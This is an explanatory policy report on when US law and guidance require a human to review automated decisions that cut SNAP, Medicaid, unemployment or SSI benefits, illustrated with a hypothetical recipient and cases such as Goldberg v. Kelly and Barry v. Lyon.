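# Human Review Before Automated Systems Cut Public Benefits

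## What does it mean to require human review before benefits are cut?

Government agencies use software to check whether people still qualify for public benefits such as food assistance, health coverage and unemployment insurance. A *human review mandate* is a rule that a person must examine and confirm an adverse action before it takes effect. An *adverse action* is a decision that denies, reduces, suspends or ends someone's benefits, or that imposes a penalty or repayment. Where no mandate applies, an agency may be free to make a *solely automated decision*, which takes effect without a person considering the individual case.

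Mandates for human review appear in statutes, regulations, White House memoranda and agency guidance, and they differ a good deal in what they require the reviewer to do. Defining human review is difficult partly because cutting a benefit takes several steps, and a person may be involved in only one of them.

### One wage match from start to finish

Ruth lives with her son and receives benefits from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps. States run SNAP, and a federal agency, the Food and Nutrition Administration (FNS), oversees them. The agency was called the Food and Nutrition Service until June 1, 2026. When Ruth applied in July, she reported her only current income, $1,300 a month from a bakery.

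In September the state runs a *computer match*, an automated comparison of benefit records with another database, in this case the wages that employers reported for April through June. The match finds $7,800 from a warehouse, which is correct because Ruth worked there until late June. The state's software divides this by three, adds the resulting $2,600 a month to her bakery pay and puts her over the income limit. The data about Ruth are accurate but irrelevant, which *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) lists as one of the ways an automated government decision can go wrong.

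A person could first step in at the match. Under the federal SNAP regulations in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), wage data of this kind count as unverified when they arrive. Before cutting benefits, the state must normally carry out *independent verification*, which means using another source to establish the amount, whether the household really had access to the money, and when. Checking the timing would clear Ruth. The state can ask the warehouse, or it can write to her and give her 10 days to answer. If the match had turned up unemployment benefits instead, the state could have gone straight to a notice, because the regulations treat those records as verified on receipt unless the state has reason to doubt them.

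The state must first decide whether to pursue the match now or wait until Ruth's next scheduled report or renewal. It must follow up at once if the information is less than 60 days old and Ruth had a duty to report it, or if it appears to conflict significantly with what the state relied on when it approved her. Otherwise it must wait. Ruth's spring wages are too old for the 60-day test, so the state must follow up now only if the conflict appears significant. A caseworker can judge that case by case, or a programmer can set a dollar threshold in advance. States also differ in how they contact households. The Missouri Department of Social Services' *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Manual* requires staff in some of these situations to telephone the household first, and write only if they cannot reach it.

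Suppose the state writes to Ruth, but the letter gets lost and she does not reply. The regulations then require the agency to send a notice of adverse action, and the cut moves forward even though nobody has checked the wages.

The second place for a person is in deciding the case. A caseworker who opened Ruth's file might see that the warehouse job ended before she applied, and drop the matter. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report for two advocacy groups, describes several ways a person can be involved in a single decision. A worker may receive a finished result and keep or change it, use the result as one aid to her own decision, or only supply information and leave the final decision to the system. The worker decides the case in the first two arrangements, but keeping or changing a finished result exposes her to *automation bias*, the tendency to favour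 a computer's suggestion and overlook evidence against it.

The system then prepares several thousand notices overnight, including Ruth's. In the morning a supervisor glances at the total, sees no error messages and releases the batch. Ruth's benefits would not have stopped without that click, yet the supervisor knows nothing about her. When AI informs a decision in the food programs, USDA's *Framework for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends that a trained person with authority to override the system validate each adverse recommendation and answer for it. The framework does not count watching a batch process run as a sufficient safeguard.

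Under *Notice of adverse action* in the eCFR, the state must mail Ruth's letter at least 10 days before the cut takes effect. The letter must explain the proposed action, the reason for it and her right to a hearing, and include a telephone number and, "if possible", the name of someone to contact. Landau and colleagues think every affected individual should also learn whether a person or a program made the decision, but the rule doesn't list this among the required contents.

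The appeal is the last stage at which a person can review the case. If Ruth requests a hearing within the notice period, she can keep her benefits while she waits, but she may have to repay them if she loses. If she does not request one, her benefits stop, quite possibly without any official ever having looked at her case.

### Four duties that pass for one

Ruth's case involves four separate duties: to verify the facts, to contact the recipient, to have an official decide, and to offer a hearing. People who call for "a human in the loop" may mean any of them. The state in the story wrote to Ruth and offered her a hearing, but it didn't verify the facts or have an official decide.

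Suppose instead that the software, on finding the warehouse wages, had queried a commercial payroll database and learned that the job was over. The facts would have been right even though no person had checked them. *How to Streamline Verification of Eligibility for Medicaid and SNAP*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research institute, lists one such database, Equifax's The Work Number, among the sources that can verify income for both programs. It lists quarterly wage data, the kind used to flag Ruth, as usable for Medicaid only. The verification paragraphs of the SNAP regulations don't rule out an automated check, since they place the duty to verify on "the State agency" and allow it to contact an income source by whatever means suit the situation.

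A caseworker could read "$7,800", compare it with the income limit and approve the closure. That would satisfy a rule that requires only human review, because an official made the decision, but Ruth would still lose her food benefit over a job she no longer has. The automated process protects her better than this review does, which is a reason to examine what any review rule requires the reviewer to check, as well as whether it requires a reviewer.

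### What the Constitution settles

The leading constitutional case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), shows the same separation in reverse, because the agency lost despite having several levels of human review. Welfare recipients challenged New York City's procedure for ending aid. A caseworker who doubted someone's eligibility first had to discuss those doubts with the recipient. If the doubts remained, the caseworker recommended termination to a supervisor, who, if he agreed, sent the recipient a letter with the reasons. The recipient then had seven days to ask a higher official to review the record, and could add a written statement.

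Up to three officials could therefore consider a case before the money stopped. The Court still held the procedure unconstitutional because recipients could not appear in person before the official who made the final decision, give oral evidence or question the witnesses against them. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, called the issue "narrow" and concluded that due process requires an evidentiary hearing before benefits end. The person who presides must be impartial and must not have taken part in the decision under review. A footnote added that a state need not hold a preliminary hearing if it keeps paying until the full hearing. SNAP's continued benefits work this way.

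Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to extend the rule to Social Security disability benefits, finding that a full hearing after payments stopped was enough. Courts still use the test from that decision, weighing the individual's interest, the risk of error under the existing procedure together with the likely value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost.

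Both cases concern notice and the timing of a hearing. Neither settles who, or what, may make the initial finding that a recipient no longer qualifies. *Goldberg* requires an impartial official at the hearing, which takes place only if the recipient wants one. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban accordingly describe due process as guaranteeing "at least some limited human oversight": notice, an explanation, and a human hearing officer for those who contest the decision. One could argue from *Mathews* that a human must check an error-prone match before anyone loses benefits because of it. But that argument is about accuracy, so a state might answer it by improving automated verification.

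Any duty to involve a person in the first decision must therefore come from other sources. For SNAP, federal law reserves certain decisions to *merit staff*, public employees hired under a merit personnel system. For some computer matches, the Privacy Act also requires agencies to verify the information. Other sources include state statutes and a good deal of guidance, much of it written for a particular kind of technology.

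### Which systems the rules reach

At least three kinds of automation may have processed Ruth's file. *Data matching* found the warehouse wages. *Rule-based software*, which applies conditions that people wrote in advance, compared her income with the limit. *Robotic process automation* may have produced the letter. The Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo to state agencies, defines this as software "bots" programmed to perform specific tasks in an existing system by rule-based, non-discretionary logic. *Machine learning*, in which an algorithm improves at a task by training on data, was not necessarily involved. It would have been if, for example, the state used a model trained on past cases to choose which matches to pursue.

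These distinctions determine which protections apply. In 2024, USDA recommended that AI systems not directly make adverse decisions, such as denying, reducing or terminating benefits. But its definition of AI excluded robotic process automation and any system that only executes human-defined rules, so it would not cover the match, the division by three or the letter. USDA "strongly encouraged" states to apply the principles to other automated systems, but a state could decline and still follow the framework as written.

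Advocates for recipients tend to reject such a narrow definition. In *Principles for Fairer, More Responsive Automated Decision-Making Systems*, published by the National Health Law Program, Machledt and Edwards (2023) include simple protocols that settle coverage with little or no active human judgment. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban do much the same, arguing that programmers can mistranslate a rule into code, that the data may be wrong or incomplete, and that any automated system removes the chance for someone to notice an unusual circumstance. When such a system fails, it also fails for many people at once. They acknowledge the opposing view that software that only applies eligibility rules has its own uses and problems and should be treated separately. A mandate that covered every calculation would also reach almost everything a benefits office does. Still, if the aim is to prevent wrongful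 cuts, the broad definition seems better, since Ruth's trouble came from simple arithmetic.

### Why software may approve but not deny

Some rules depend on the outcome rather than the technology. The Food and Nutrition Service memo lists systems already in use in Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico that automatically process the periodic reports of households whose circumstances have not changed. If a report is incomplete or shows a change, the software creates a task for a worker. Medicaid has a similar arrangement. Machledt and Edwards explain that the Affordable Care Act requires states to renew coverage automatically where they can, and otherwise to send the recipient a form with the known information already filled in.

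The usual justification is that wrongful terminations do more harm than wrongful approvals. A wrongful approval costs the agency money. A wrongful termination, as the U.S. Supreme Court put it in *Goldberg*, may take from an eligible person "the very means by which to live while he waits". The Court conceded that the state would probably never recover wrongful payments, and Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying money it did not owe. Letting machines approve but not deny benefits is therefore a choice to put the burden of error on the government, which is better able to bear it. Automatic approval is also easier to justify when a recipient reports no change, because a worker would have very little to interpret.

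Texas is an exception on the same federal list. A bot there compares SNAP records with data from the state's vital statistics bureau and the Social Security Administration. When it finds a perfect match for a death in a one-person household, it updates the case to send a notice of adverse action. Because the automated cut is limited to these households, it leaves nobody without food if the records are right, and the notice gives anyone wrongly listed as dead a chance to object.

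The line between approving and denying benefits is blurry, because benefits can also end when a recipient does nothing. Under the regulations in the eCFR, a household that fails to file a required periodic report gets a reminder and 10 more days, and then the state must end its participation. Software that can only approve cases will not act on such a household, but its benefits will still end after the deadline. Anyone drafting a ban on automated denials has to decide whether it covers cases like Ruth's, which closed over an unanswered letter.

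## What must be checked before a computer match can cut benefits?

Ruth's state had to follow SNAP's own rules on unverified wage data. When a match uses federal records, a more general law, the Privacy Act of 1974, may also apply. Congress added rules on computer matching to the Act in 1988, and they cover computerized comparisons of records whether an agency uses AI or a simple lookup program.

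The central provision is section 552a(p) of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. It forbids an agency to suspend, end, reduce or finally deny someone's benefit because of a match until the agency has independently verified the information, notified the person and given them time to reply.

### The steps between a match and a cut

Where money is involved, independent verification covers the same points as in SNAP: the amount, the person's access to it and the timing. Suppose a match finds a $9,000 bank account in the name of a man who receives disability payments. Among other things, the agency would have to find out whether he could spend the money himself or only held the account jointly with his mother. It probably couldn't settle the question about his mother without somebody asking him. But the Act places the duty on "the agency" and doesn't explicitly require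 an official to do the verification or decide the case afterwards.

An agency can skip verification if a Data Integrity Board allows it. Every federal agency that takes part in matching must have such a board, made up of senior officials, including the inspector general if the agency has one. Since 1990, a board has been able to grant the exception if the information is limited to the recipient's identity and the amount the source agency pays them under a federal benefit program, and if the board has a high degree of confidence that the information is accurate. When a state receives the data, the board of the federal agency that supplied the data decides.

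The exception makes sense when one agency tells another what it pays someone each month, because the paying agency should know the amount. But the board judges the data as a whole and in advance, which doesn't help a person whose record is wrong. That person has to rely on the notice, which is still required under the exception.

The notice must state what the agency found and tell the recipient that they can contest it. The agency must then wait until the program's response period ends. If no statute or regulation sets one, the agency must wait 30 days from mailing the notice. Because 30 days is only the default, a program with a shorter response period can act sooner. An agency may also act before the period ends if it determines that waiting could threaten public health or safety.

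### Matches outside the Privacy Act

The matching rules for benefits apply only if at least one side of the comparison is a system of records that a federal agency controls. If Ruth's wages came from her state's own files, the Act did not cover her match. The Act also protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, which excludes people such as refugees who do not yet have green cards.

Some matches that do use federal records are also exempt. For instance, an agency may compare its own files and cut a benefit based on the result without following these steps. Congress has also exempted various matches of tax information and, since 2010, matches that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) or its inspector general performs to look for potential fraud, waste and abuse. The exemption for fraud searches is odd because a false match in one can do a recipient particular harm,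 although a program's own rules on notice and hearings still apply.

In 2025 the government loosened the rules for Do Not Pay, a Treasury system that agencies use to check payments against a central collection of databases. The system relies on data matching, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments*. Agencies must ordinarily sign a formal matching agreement before they run a matching program. A March 2025 executive order directed the Treasury to use its power to waive that requirement, and the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Waiver of Computer Matching Agreements for Do Not Pay* (2025) announced a waiver from September 10, 2025 to September 10, 2029. HHS described the waiver in a 2026 notice about one of its own matches.

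Even with the waiver, an agency must check a match before using it to cut benefits. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the conditions. Its *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay* (2025) states that agencies must verify the information independently and give the individual notice and a chance to contest it. They must also publish a notice of the match and wait through a 30-day public comment period.

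The waiver weakens scrutiny of the data before matching begins. A matching agreement must describe any assessments of the records' accuracy, and it expires after at most 18 months unless the parties renew it. Agencies using the waiver instead sign a data sharing agreement with the Treasury. OMB requires that agreement to explain how the agencies will verify matches, but does not list accuracy assessments among the minimum contents. Someone wrongly listed as dead therefore depends more on verification after the match.

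### Barry v. Lyon: a correct match and the wrong question

A cut can be unlawful even when the Privacy Act does not apply. Michigan barred public assistance to anyone with an outstanding felony warrant, and it enforced the ban by comparing its own list of recipients with the warrants in its state police database. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), when the matching program, called the "fugitive felon interface," found a match, it automatically closed the person's SNAP file and generated a notice.

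Walter Barry, a man with a mental disability who lived with his mother in Detroit, received $186 a month in benefits. In December 2012 he got a notice that his benefits would end because of a "criminal justice disqualification". His mother took him to the police, who fingerprinted him and confirmed in writing that he had no criminal history with their department. On January 31, 2013, the day before the cut, an administrative law judge ordered the agency to reinstate him.

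In May, an employee of the agency's inspector general checked the police database and confirmed that it held a 1989 warrant in Walter Barry's name. Barry's caseworker noted that "the worker had to follow procedure and close the case again." About 25 years earlier, Barry's brother had given Walter's name when he was arrested. Barry received his July benefits only after he sued.

At least two employees had considered Barry's case by then, and one had verified the match. But she had checked it against the same database that produced it, so her review could not have caught the mistake.

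The court's main objection was that Michigan had treated a warrant as enough to disqualify someone. Federal law disqualifies people who are "fleeing to avoid prosecution" or custody for a felony and whom the authorities are "actively seeking". A warrant alone establishes neither, because its subject may not know that it exists and the police may not plan to enforce it. Donitha Copeland, another plaintiff, lost her benefits over bad checks that somebody else had written in Kalamazoo, a city she had never visited. To clear her name, she had to travel there, turn herself in and spend eight hours in jail.

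The Sixth Circuit upheld an injunction that barred Michigan from automatically disqualifying people based on a warrant alone. It also agreed that the notices violated due process. The notices did not identify the disqualified household member, the charge or the police force that had issued the warrant. The agency told recipients to call the police and instructed its staff not to disclose that the problem was a fugitive warrant.

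The injunction did not require a caseworker to decide every case. How much of the decision a state can automate depends on what it has to find. A federal rule that took effect in November 2015 lets states use either of two tests. The first requires the state to establish, among other things, that the person knew or should have expected that there was a warrant and took some action to avoid arrest, which calls for judgment about the person's state of mind. The second requires a law enforcement officer to present a warrant for escape or flight. A computer could recognize such a warrant much more easily.

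The ACLU of Michigan, which represented the plaintiffs, reports in *Food Assistance Cut Off Without Due Process* that the class included about 20,000 people, who were owed an estimated $60 million in benefits.

### Unemployment insurance: staff must find fraud

Federal guidance on unemployment insurance is unusually direct about who must decide. States use federal grants to administer the program, and the Department of Labor's *Federal Requirements to Protect Individual Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention* (2015) sets out what they must do to keep them. Officials usually call this letter UIPL 01-16.

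The letter says that states may not use automated systems to determine overpayments or fraud "without the input of agency staff". Staff must independently verify every match, including matches that the Privacy Act doesn't cover. For fraud, staff must also make the determination themselves. The department requires this because fraud cases depend on credibility and intent, which an automated system may not decide. Michigan's unemployment agency had recently let software decide these questions.

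The Department of Labor later relaxed the rule for overpayments that do not involve fraud. Its *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention* allows a state to issue an overpayment determination in these cases without staff involvement if the claimant does not respond to a proper notice and the state has enough information from the employer or another party to establish both the overpayment and its amount for a given week.

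Ruth's lost letter would have harmed her less under these rules. States may not spread a quarter's wages across its weeks if they have no other information about when the person earned the money. This rules out the kind of calculation that put Ruth over the SNAP limit. States must also make reasonable attempts to reach the claimant, by telephone or email if they have those details, and record the attempts. If the claimant still does not answer, the state may stop current payments for failure to respond, as long as it warned the claimant beforehand and offers an appeal. But it may not treat the silence as proof that earlier payments were wrong.

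The Department of Labor also gives "independent verification" a narrower meaning than the Privacy Act's text does. The state must check the match with a different source, such as the employer or the claimant, and a second database is not enough. This would exclude the automated payroll query that might have cleared Ruth, so the rule can delay a correct decision in the claimant's favor. The argument for the rule is that databases often copy from one another, so an employer who reports the wrong Social Security number may put the same error into several of them.

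Even when the employer confirms the match, the state must give the claimant a chance to respond. If the state detects a possible problem on a Tuesday, it must normally make a determination by the Friday of the following week or keep paying. This deadline protects claimants from open-ended suspensions, but it leaves staff at most ten days to investigate.

The letter is guidance, though the Department of Labor presents it as a statement of what federal law already requires. The clauses of the Social Security Act that the department quotes require methods of administration "reasonably calculated to insure full payment" when benefits are due, and a fair hearing for people whose claims the state denies. They do not mention automated decisions, so the ban on automated fraud findings is the department's interpretation, and a state that disagreed could challenge it.

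The legal basis for requiring checks is clearer for some matches. States often check claims against the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database of people who have recently started jobs. HHS runs the directory and uses its own statutory authority to require states to follow the Privacy Act's matching rules if they want access.

The page for the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-16* lists the guidance as active, with no fixed expiration date. It may matter more now than it did in 2015, since The Century Foundation's *Can AI Improve America’s Unemployment Safety Net* reports that states are increasingly using AI to process claims and flag fraud. The letter refers to automated systems in general, so it applies whether or not a state's software counts as AI.

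### Medicaid: the state must ask the recipient

Medicaid's main rule on data matches is a binding regulation, 42 CFR 435.952. Under it, a state may not end or reduce someone's coverage because of information from a data match unless it has first asked that person for more information and given proper notice and hearing rights. A reasonable explanation from the person may resolve the discrepancy.

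Under the regulation, states must also ignore differences that do not affect eligibility. If a recipient reports income of $900 a month, the database shows $1,100 and both figures are below the limit, the state must treat them as compatible and may not demand more paperwork. A computer can apply this test on its own. Medicaid's automatic renewals work on the same principle. These rules do not require a caseworker to make the final decision, so a person whose renewal form gets lost in the mail can lose coverage without a caseworker deciding the case.

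The work requirements in the 2025 budget law, Public Law 119-21, follow this pattern. By January 2027, states must require many adults in the Medicaid expansion group to show 80 hours a month of work or other approved activity. States must verify this from data such as payroll records where possible. If they can't, they must send a notice, give the person 30 days to show compliance or an exemption, and keep an existing enrollee covered in the meantime. Before disenrolling anyone, the state must determine whether the person qualifies for Medicaid on some other basis. The statute does not assign that determination to a human official, and it leaves further detail to an interim rule due by June 2026.

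HHS has addressed human review more directly, but only in recommendations. In April 2024, HHS (2024) published a plan for state, local, tribal and territorial governments that use AI to run the benefits it funds. HHS places AI tools that recommend an eligibility decision to a caseworker in its highest category of risk, along with tools that make the decision themselves. It also warns that human approval can become a "rubber stamp".

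To prevent this, the plan advises that reviewers should know what kinds of error to look for, have a workload that leaves time to look, and have authority to change the result. Staff who use AI to calculate benefits could learn to do the calculation without it so they can tell when it is wrong. HHS also suggests that agencies watch reviewers at work under real conditions. If staff are accepting results without proper scrutiny, the agency may stop using the AI until it has changed the process and retrained them. Agencies still need to fix the cause of a system's errors, even if they add a reviewer.

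It is unclear whether the plan is still in force. HHS wrote it because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required one, and aligned it with a 2024 White House memorandum. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and OMB replaced the memorandum that April, but neither step withdrew the plan. Its status matters little legally, because HHS described the recommendations as "not mandatory" from the start. A state that ignores them still has to follow the Medicaid regulations.

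### Social Security: an automatic cut, with consent

Social Security comes closest to permitting a solely automated decision. The clearest example is in Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which pays people with low incomes who are disabled, blind or at least 65. Because payments depend on income, recipients who work must report their wages every month. Late or missing reports lead to overpayments, which the agency may later try to recover.

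A 2015 law allows the Social Security Administration to obtain wage data directly from payroll companies. The agency's *Use of Electronic Payroll Data To Improve Program Administration* (2024), a final rule that took effect in March 2025, explains that the law's purposes include preventing improper payments "without the need for verification by independent or collateral sources". Congress thus chose not to require independent verification of this data, whereas the Labor Department calls for it in unemployment insurance. Equifax currently supplies the data, and GovCIO Media's *Inside SSA's Digital First Strategy to Modernize Services* reports that the exchange was fully in place by September 2025.

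According to *Automated Wage and Employment Information from Payroll Data Providers (PDP)* (2025), in the Social Security Administration's staff manual, the system requests the previous month's wages at the start of each month. If the employer's identification number matches one already on the recipient's record, the system enters the wages and adjusts the payment. When this reduces or ends the payment, the system sends the notice automatically. The manual does not require any employee to look at the case first.

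If the record lists a job but the employer's number is different, the system holds the wages for a technician to check, but if the record lists no jobs, it creates a new entry and goes ahead. This seems backwards, because a first job for someone who has never reported working seems a better reason for a phone call than a second employer for someone who already works. The recipient may have started a new job, or a stranger may be using their identity.

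Good arguments still support the arrangement. Payroll data show what an employer paid in a particular month, so the Social Security Administration does not have to estimate monthly wages from quarterly totals. Recipients must agree to the exchange, and the agency says that more than 97 percent do when asked. Those who agree no longer have to report wages that the agency receives this way, and they do not face penalties if the payroll company gets those wages wrong. The agency's old method, in which recipients sent in pay records and staff typed them up, also produced plenty of errors.

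Consent to share data does not ensure that the data are right, and the recipient has to do most of the checking. The notice explains how to appeal and how to keep receiving payments in the meantime. Anyone who disputes the amount can send in pay stubs. If a recipient says that the job is not theirs, the Social Security Administration tells staff to look for other evidence, and to accept the recipient's word and correct the record unless they find primary wage evidence against it. This generous rule helps only recipients who read the notice and contact the agency.

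## Must a caseworker approve a cut in SNAP benefits?

A public employee usually has to make the decision, but SNAP law requires this indirectly, by restricting whom states may hire. Section 2020(e)(6)(B) of title 7, in the U.S. Code's *Administration*, requires states to use a merit system, which fills jobs on the basis of ability, to employ the people who certify households. The accompanying regulation, the eCFR's *Program administration and personnel requirements*, requires these employees to conduct certification interviews. It bars volunteers and "other non-State agency employees" from certifying applicants, with exceptions for some SSI households, rural Alaska and disaster victims.

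*Certification* means deciding whether a household qualifies and how much it should receive. A cut like Ruth's comes partway through a period for which the state has already certified her, and neither the statute nor the regulation explicitly requires merit staff to make it. The Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024), a guidance toolkit for states, treats any change to a case that may affect eligibility or benefits as part of certification. Under this guidance, only merit staff may make such changes, determine eligibility, process appeals or handle a complaint about a particular case.

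### What a contractor may do with a match

For data matching, the toolkit allows a contractor's employee to check a household against The Work Number, a payroll database, or look up whether anyone in it receives Social Security. The contractor may leave a note or an alert in the file, but a merit caseworker must follow up with the household. Contractors may not change the case record, and only merit staff may handle eligibility-related notices.

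A contractor could therefore have found Ruth's warehouse wages, but a public employee would have had to follow up with her, decide how to treat her failure to respond and issue the notice. The toolkit does not prescribe how carefully that employee must review the file, so a hasty approval would comply with it.

The Food and Nutrition Service (FNS) set these limits after states had tried outsourcing. In November 2009 Kevin Concannon, an under secretary of agriculture, wrote to every state's SNAP commissioner that outsourcing parts of the application process had made enrollment "more complex and cumbersome" without helping the program, according to the agency's later summary of his letter. In January 2010 FNS issued guidance on which outsourced tasks needed its approval. The 2024 toolkit attributes the problems to processes that passed a case through many hands and to contract staff who did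 not know the program well enough. It reports substantial losses to the federal government as well as harm to households.

That history concerns contractors. The regulation is even older, dating from 1978, and still mentions food coupons and household records kept on cards and tapes.

### Whether the rule reaches software

The merit-staff rule arguably limits automation. If only merit staff may determine eligibility, software may not. It would be strange if a state could not give the decision to a trained contractor but could give it to the contractor's software.

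The statute's wording weakens this argument. The text governs how a state employs the "personnel utilized" in certification, so, read literally, a state that used no personnel would not violate it. The same section also directs the Secretary of Agriculture to set standards for identifying major changes in how a state runs SNAP, including a substantial increase in reliance on automated systems for work that merit staff used to do. A state that makes such a change must notify the Secretary and collect whatever information the Secretary requires to find and correct any harm to program integrity or access. Congress is unlikely to have required notice of a change it had already banned.

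But the clause on major changes doesn't settle how much of the work a computer may take over. Caseworkers also used to gather pay records and compare them with a file, and a state can automate both tasks and still leave the decision to an employee. FNS takes roughly this position. Its memo on advanced automation allows bots to do tasks that the state's existing eligibility system or its non-merit staff could already do, and requires the bots to comply with the merit-staff rule.

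I̶n̶ practice this gives a state two ways to justify a bot.

It can show that a contractor would be allowed to do the same task, or that the state's computer already does it. The second justification is broad, because eligibility systems have calculated benefits and printed letters for decades.

Most of the state tools that FNS lists in the memo leave decisions that need judgment to a worker. Georgia has a bot that prepares some renewal applications when the applicant has supplied electronic documents for everything reported. It fills in the information and flags mismatches with the state's existing records, and a merit worker then reviews the case and renews it. Georgia's virtual agents also take reports of a new address or a change in who lives in the household, but a worker handles updates that need judgment. In New Mexico, a program called BabyBot takes information from hospital staff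 who make provisional eligibility decisions, copies it into the case file, and creates a task for a caseworker.

### When a state needs permission

The eCFR's *Major changes in program design* requires a state to tell FNS about a major change at least 120 days before starting it or signing a contract for it. Cutting merit staff by 5 percent in a year also counts as a major change, so a state that replaced many caseworkers with software might have to report it on both grounds. FNS does not have to approve the change in advance, but it advises states to wait for its acknowledgment because it can make them reverse a change that breaks the rules.

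FNS treats AI more strictly. Under the automation memo, a state must get approval before it uses AI or any kind of advanced automation that FNS has not already listed as a major change. FNS mentions machine learning and software that uses logic to flag records for more review than usual. The state must explain how it will limit bias, how the tool will affect access to the program and the duties of merit staff, and how it will audit individual actions when someone appeals. If a model had marked Ruth's case as high-risk, for example, the state would need some way to reconstruct, before her hearing, what the model did.

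Oddly, this means that a tool that only chooses which files a caseworker should read needs permission, while a simple bot that starts the process of ending someone's benefits may need only a notification. The reason is that anyone can read a bot's rules and predict what it will do, whereas a scoring model may direct extra scrutiny at one group of recipients without anybody noticing. But for the household, a notice of adverse action is much more serious than a second look at its file.

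The Food and Nutrition Service (FNS) first issued the memo in January 2024, citing President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI as one reason for requiring approval. In February 2025, about a month after President Trump revoked the order, FNS issued a revision that removed the citation and dropped equity from the list of considerations. The state examples and the division between notification and approval stayed the same. The revision still requires states to explain how they will monitor a tool's "accuracy and equity", which suggests that the editing was light.

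The revision also includes a notice that guidance lacks the force of law unless a statute authorizes it or a contract incorporates it. This matters little for notification, which the statute and regulations require anyway. The approval requirement is easier to challenge, because the memo cites no regulation that requires approval for AI that otherwise follows SNAP's rules. But a state that challenged it would be disputing with FNS, which reimburses part of the state's administrative costs and can suspend or disallow that money if the state gives contractors work reserved for merit staff. The 2025 budget law weakens this threat by reducing the federal share of those costs from half to a quarter, starting in October 2026.

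### USDA's stricter advice

The merit-staff rule covers who may decide, but not how that person should review a case. USDA's April 2024 framework on AI, which covers SNAP and 15 other nutrition programs, advises that a trained person validate each adverse recommendation. Section 3.3 gives the example of a caseworker who reviews and approves every recommended denial. The supervisor who released Ruth's notice in a batch may well have been a merit employee, but she would not have met this standard.

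The same section covers closures for missing paperwork. USDA wants states to give case-specific explanations for adverse actions, both for "procedural denials" and for explicit findings that someone does not qualify. A letter telling Ruth only that she had failed to respond would probably fall short if AI had helped select her. Appeals should go to a person first, and the state should study the decisions that people overturn for patterns of error.

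A footnote adds that a person should also check any approval that, if mistaken, could leave someone with benefits to repay. States can claim back SNAP overpayments, which weakens the common assumption that approvals can safely be automated. A household that receives $150 a month too much for a year may have to repay $1,800.

USDA also warns against rubber-stamping and recommends much the same remedies as the HHS plan for Medicaid and other programs. It adds that reviewers should be able to report repeated errors to someone who can fix them.

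The framework consists of recommendations that do not bind states, and individual nutrition programs were expected to issue more specific rules later. It also excludes rule-based software, including most of the bots on the FNS list.

Executive Order 14110 required USDA to write the framework. Since the order was revoked, the framework's standing has been as unclear as the HHS plan's, and states should be cautious about treating section 3.3 as current federal policy. USDA said the framework left existing legal requirements in place, so the merit-staff rule and the right to a hearing do not depend on it.

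### Testing the Texas bot

The Texas bot is the hardest example on the FNS list to reconcile with the rest. It sends a notice of adverse action when death records perfectly match the only member of a household. Under the toolkit, a contractor could not do this, because it involves acting on information that affects eligibility and issuing an eligibility notice. FNS nevertheless acknowledged the bot as a major change that needs notification.

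The best defense of the bot is that it makes no real determination. A dead person who lived alone cannot receive SNAP, so once the death is established, no judgment is needed. On this view, the bot resembles the older eligibility systems that calculate a benefit and print the letter.

The hard part is confirming that the person has died. Requiring a perfect match should catch many typing errors, because a mistyped Social Security number will seldom come with the right name and date of birth. It cannot catch a record that correctly identifies a living person but wrongly lists them as dead. A caseworker could call the household, or check whether anyone had used the benefit card since the reported date of death. These checks are not conclusive, since a relative may have the card, but they might prevent a mistaken cut.

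The Texas bot appears to follow fixed rules, so it falls outside the definition of AI in USDA's framework, and section 3.3 does not apply to it. If Texas voluntarily applied that section's principle, the bot would not meet it, because nobody validates the individual case before the notice goes out. The framework's examples of automation that is not AI include a more cautious design, in which a bot enters data from a trusted source and flags it for a caseworker to evaluate. Texas could use its bot this way and still save staff the work of searching the records.

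How much this would help depends on how often the records are wrong, and FNS does not report how many notices the bot has sent or how many recipients turned out to be alive. If mistakes are very rare, automatic notices may be a reasonable use of limited staff time. But mistakes are hard for the people affected to correct, because they live alone and no one else in the household can open a letter they miss.

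### Pressure to let contractors decide

The merit-staff rule may be weakening. In March 2025 the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that states could choose their own staffing methods for federally funded programs unless another statute or regulation requires a particular one. SNAP seems to have such a requirement, but its statute defines merit employment partly by reference to standards that OPM sets. This gives states some room to argue that a change at OPM alters what SNAP requires.

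The Food and Nutrition Service (FNS) has not resolved the question. In *Merit Personnel and Waivers*, a memo dated May 14, 2026, FNS told states that it was still reviewing how the OPM guidance fits with the SNAP statute. In the meantime, states may apply to run demonstration projects that use non-merit staff for certification. On a separate page about merit staffing, FNS promises updated guidance. Even if FNS adopts a looser reading of the statute, it would have to amend or waive its own regulation, which bars people who do not work for the state agency from certifying applicants.

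The farm bill that reached the House floor in April 2026 would have gone further by letting states hire private companies to certify households, according to FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger organization that opposed the idea. The proposal prohibited financial conflicts of interest and explicit incentives to delay or deny benefits. It also specified that using contractors would not count as a major change, so states would not have to give advance notice or collect information about harm to recipients. Those requirements are the main ways for FNS to learn that a new arrangement is going badly.

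The House passed its farm bill 224 to 200 on April 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Farm Bill* (2026). The Senate Agriculture Committee's summary of a separate draft described a provision that would also have allowed contractors to perform certification. Negotiators from the two chambers released a joint text on December 6. The Senate Agriculture Committee's *Farm, Food, and National Security Act of 2026* (2026) contains a section titled "Staffing flexibility demonstration project", which suggests that they settled on a trial instead of general permission. FNS can already approve demonstration projects, so the section's effect will depend on the project's terms.

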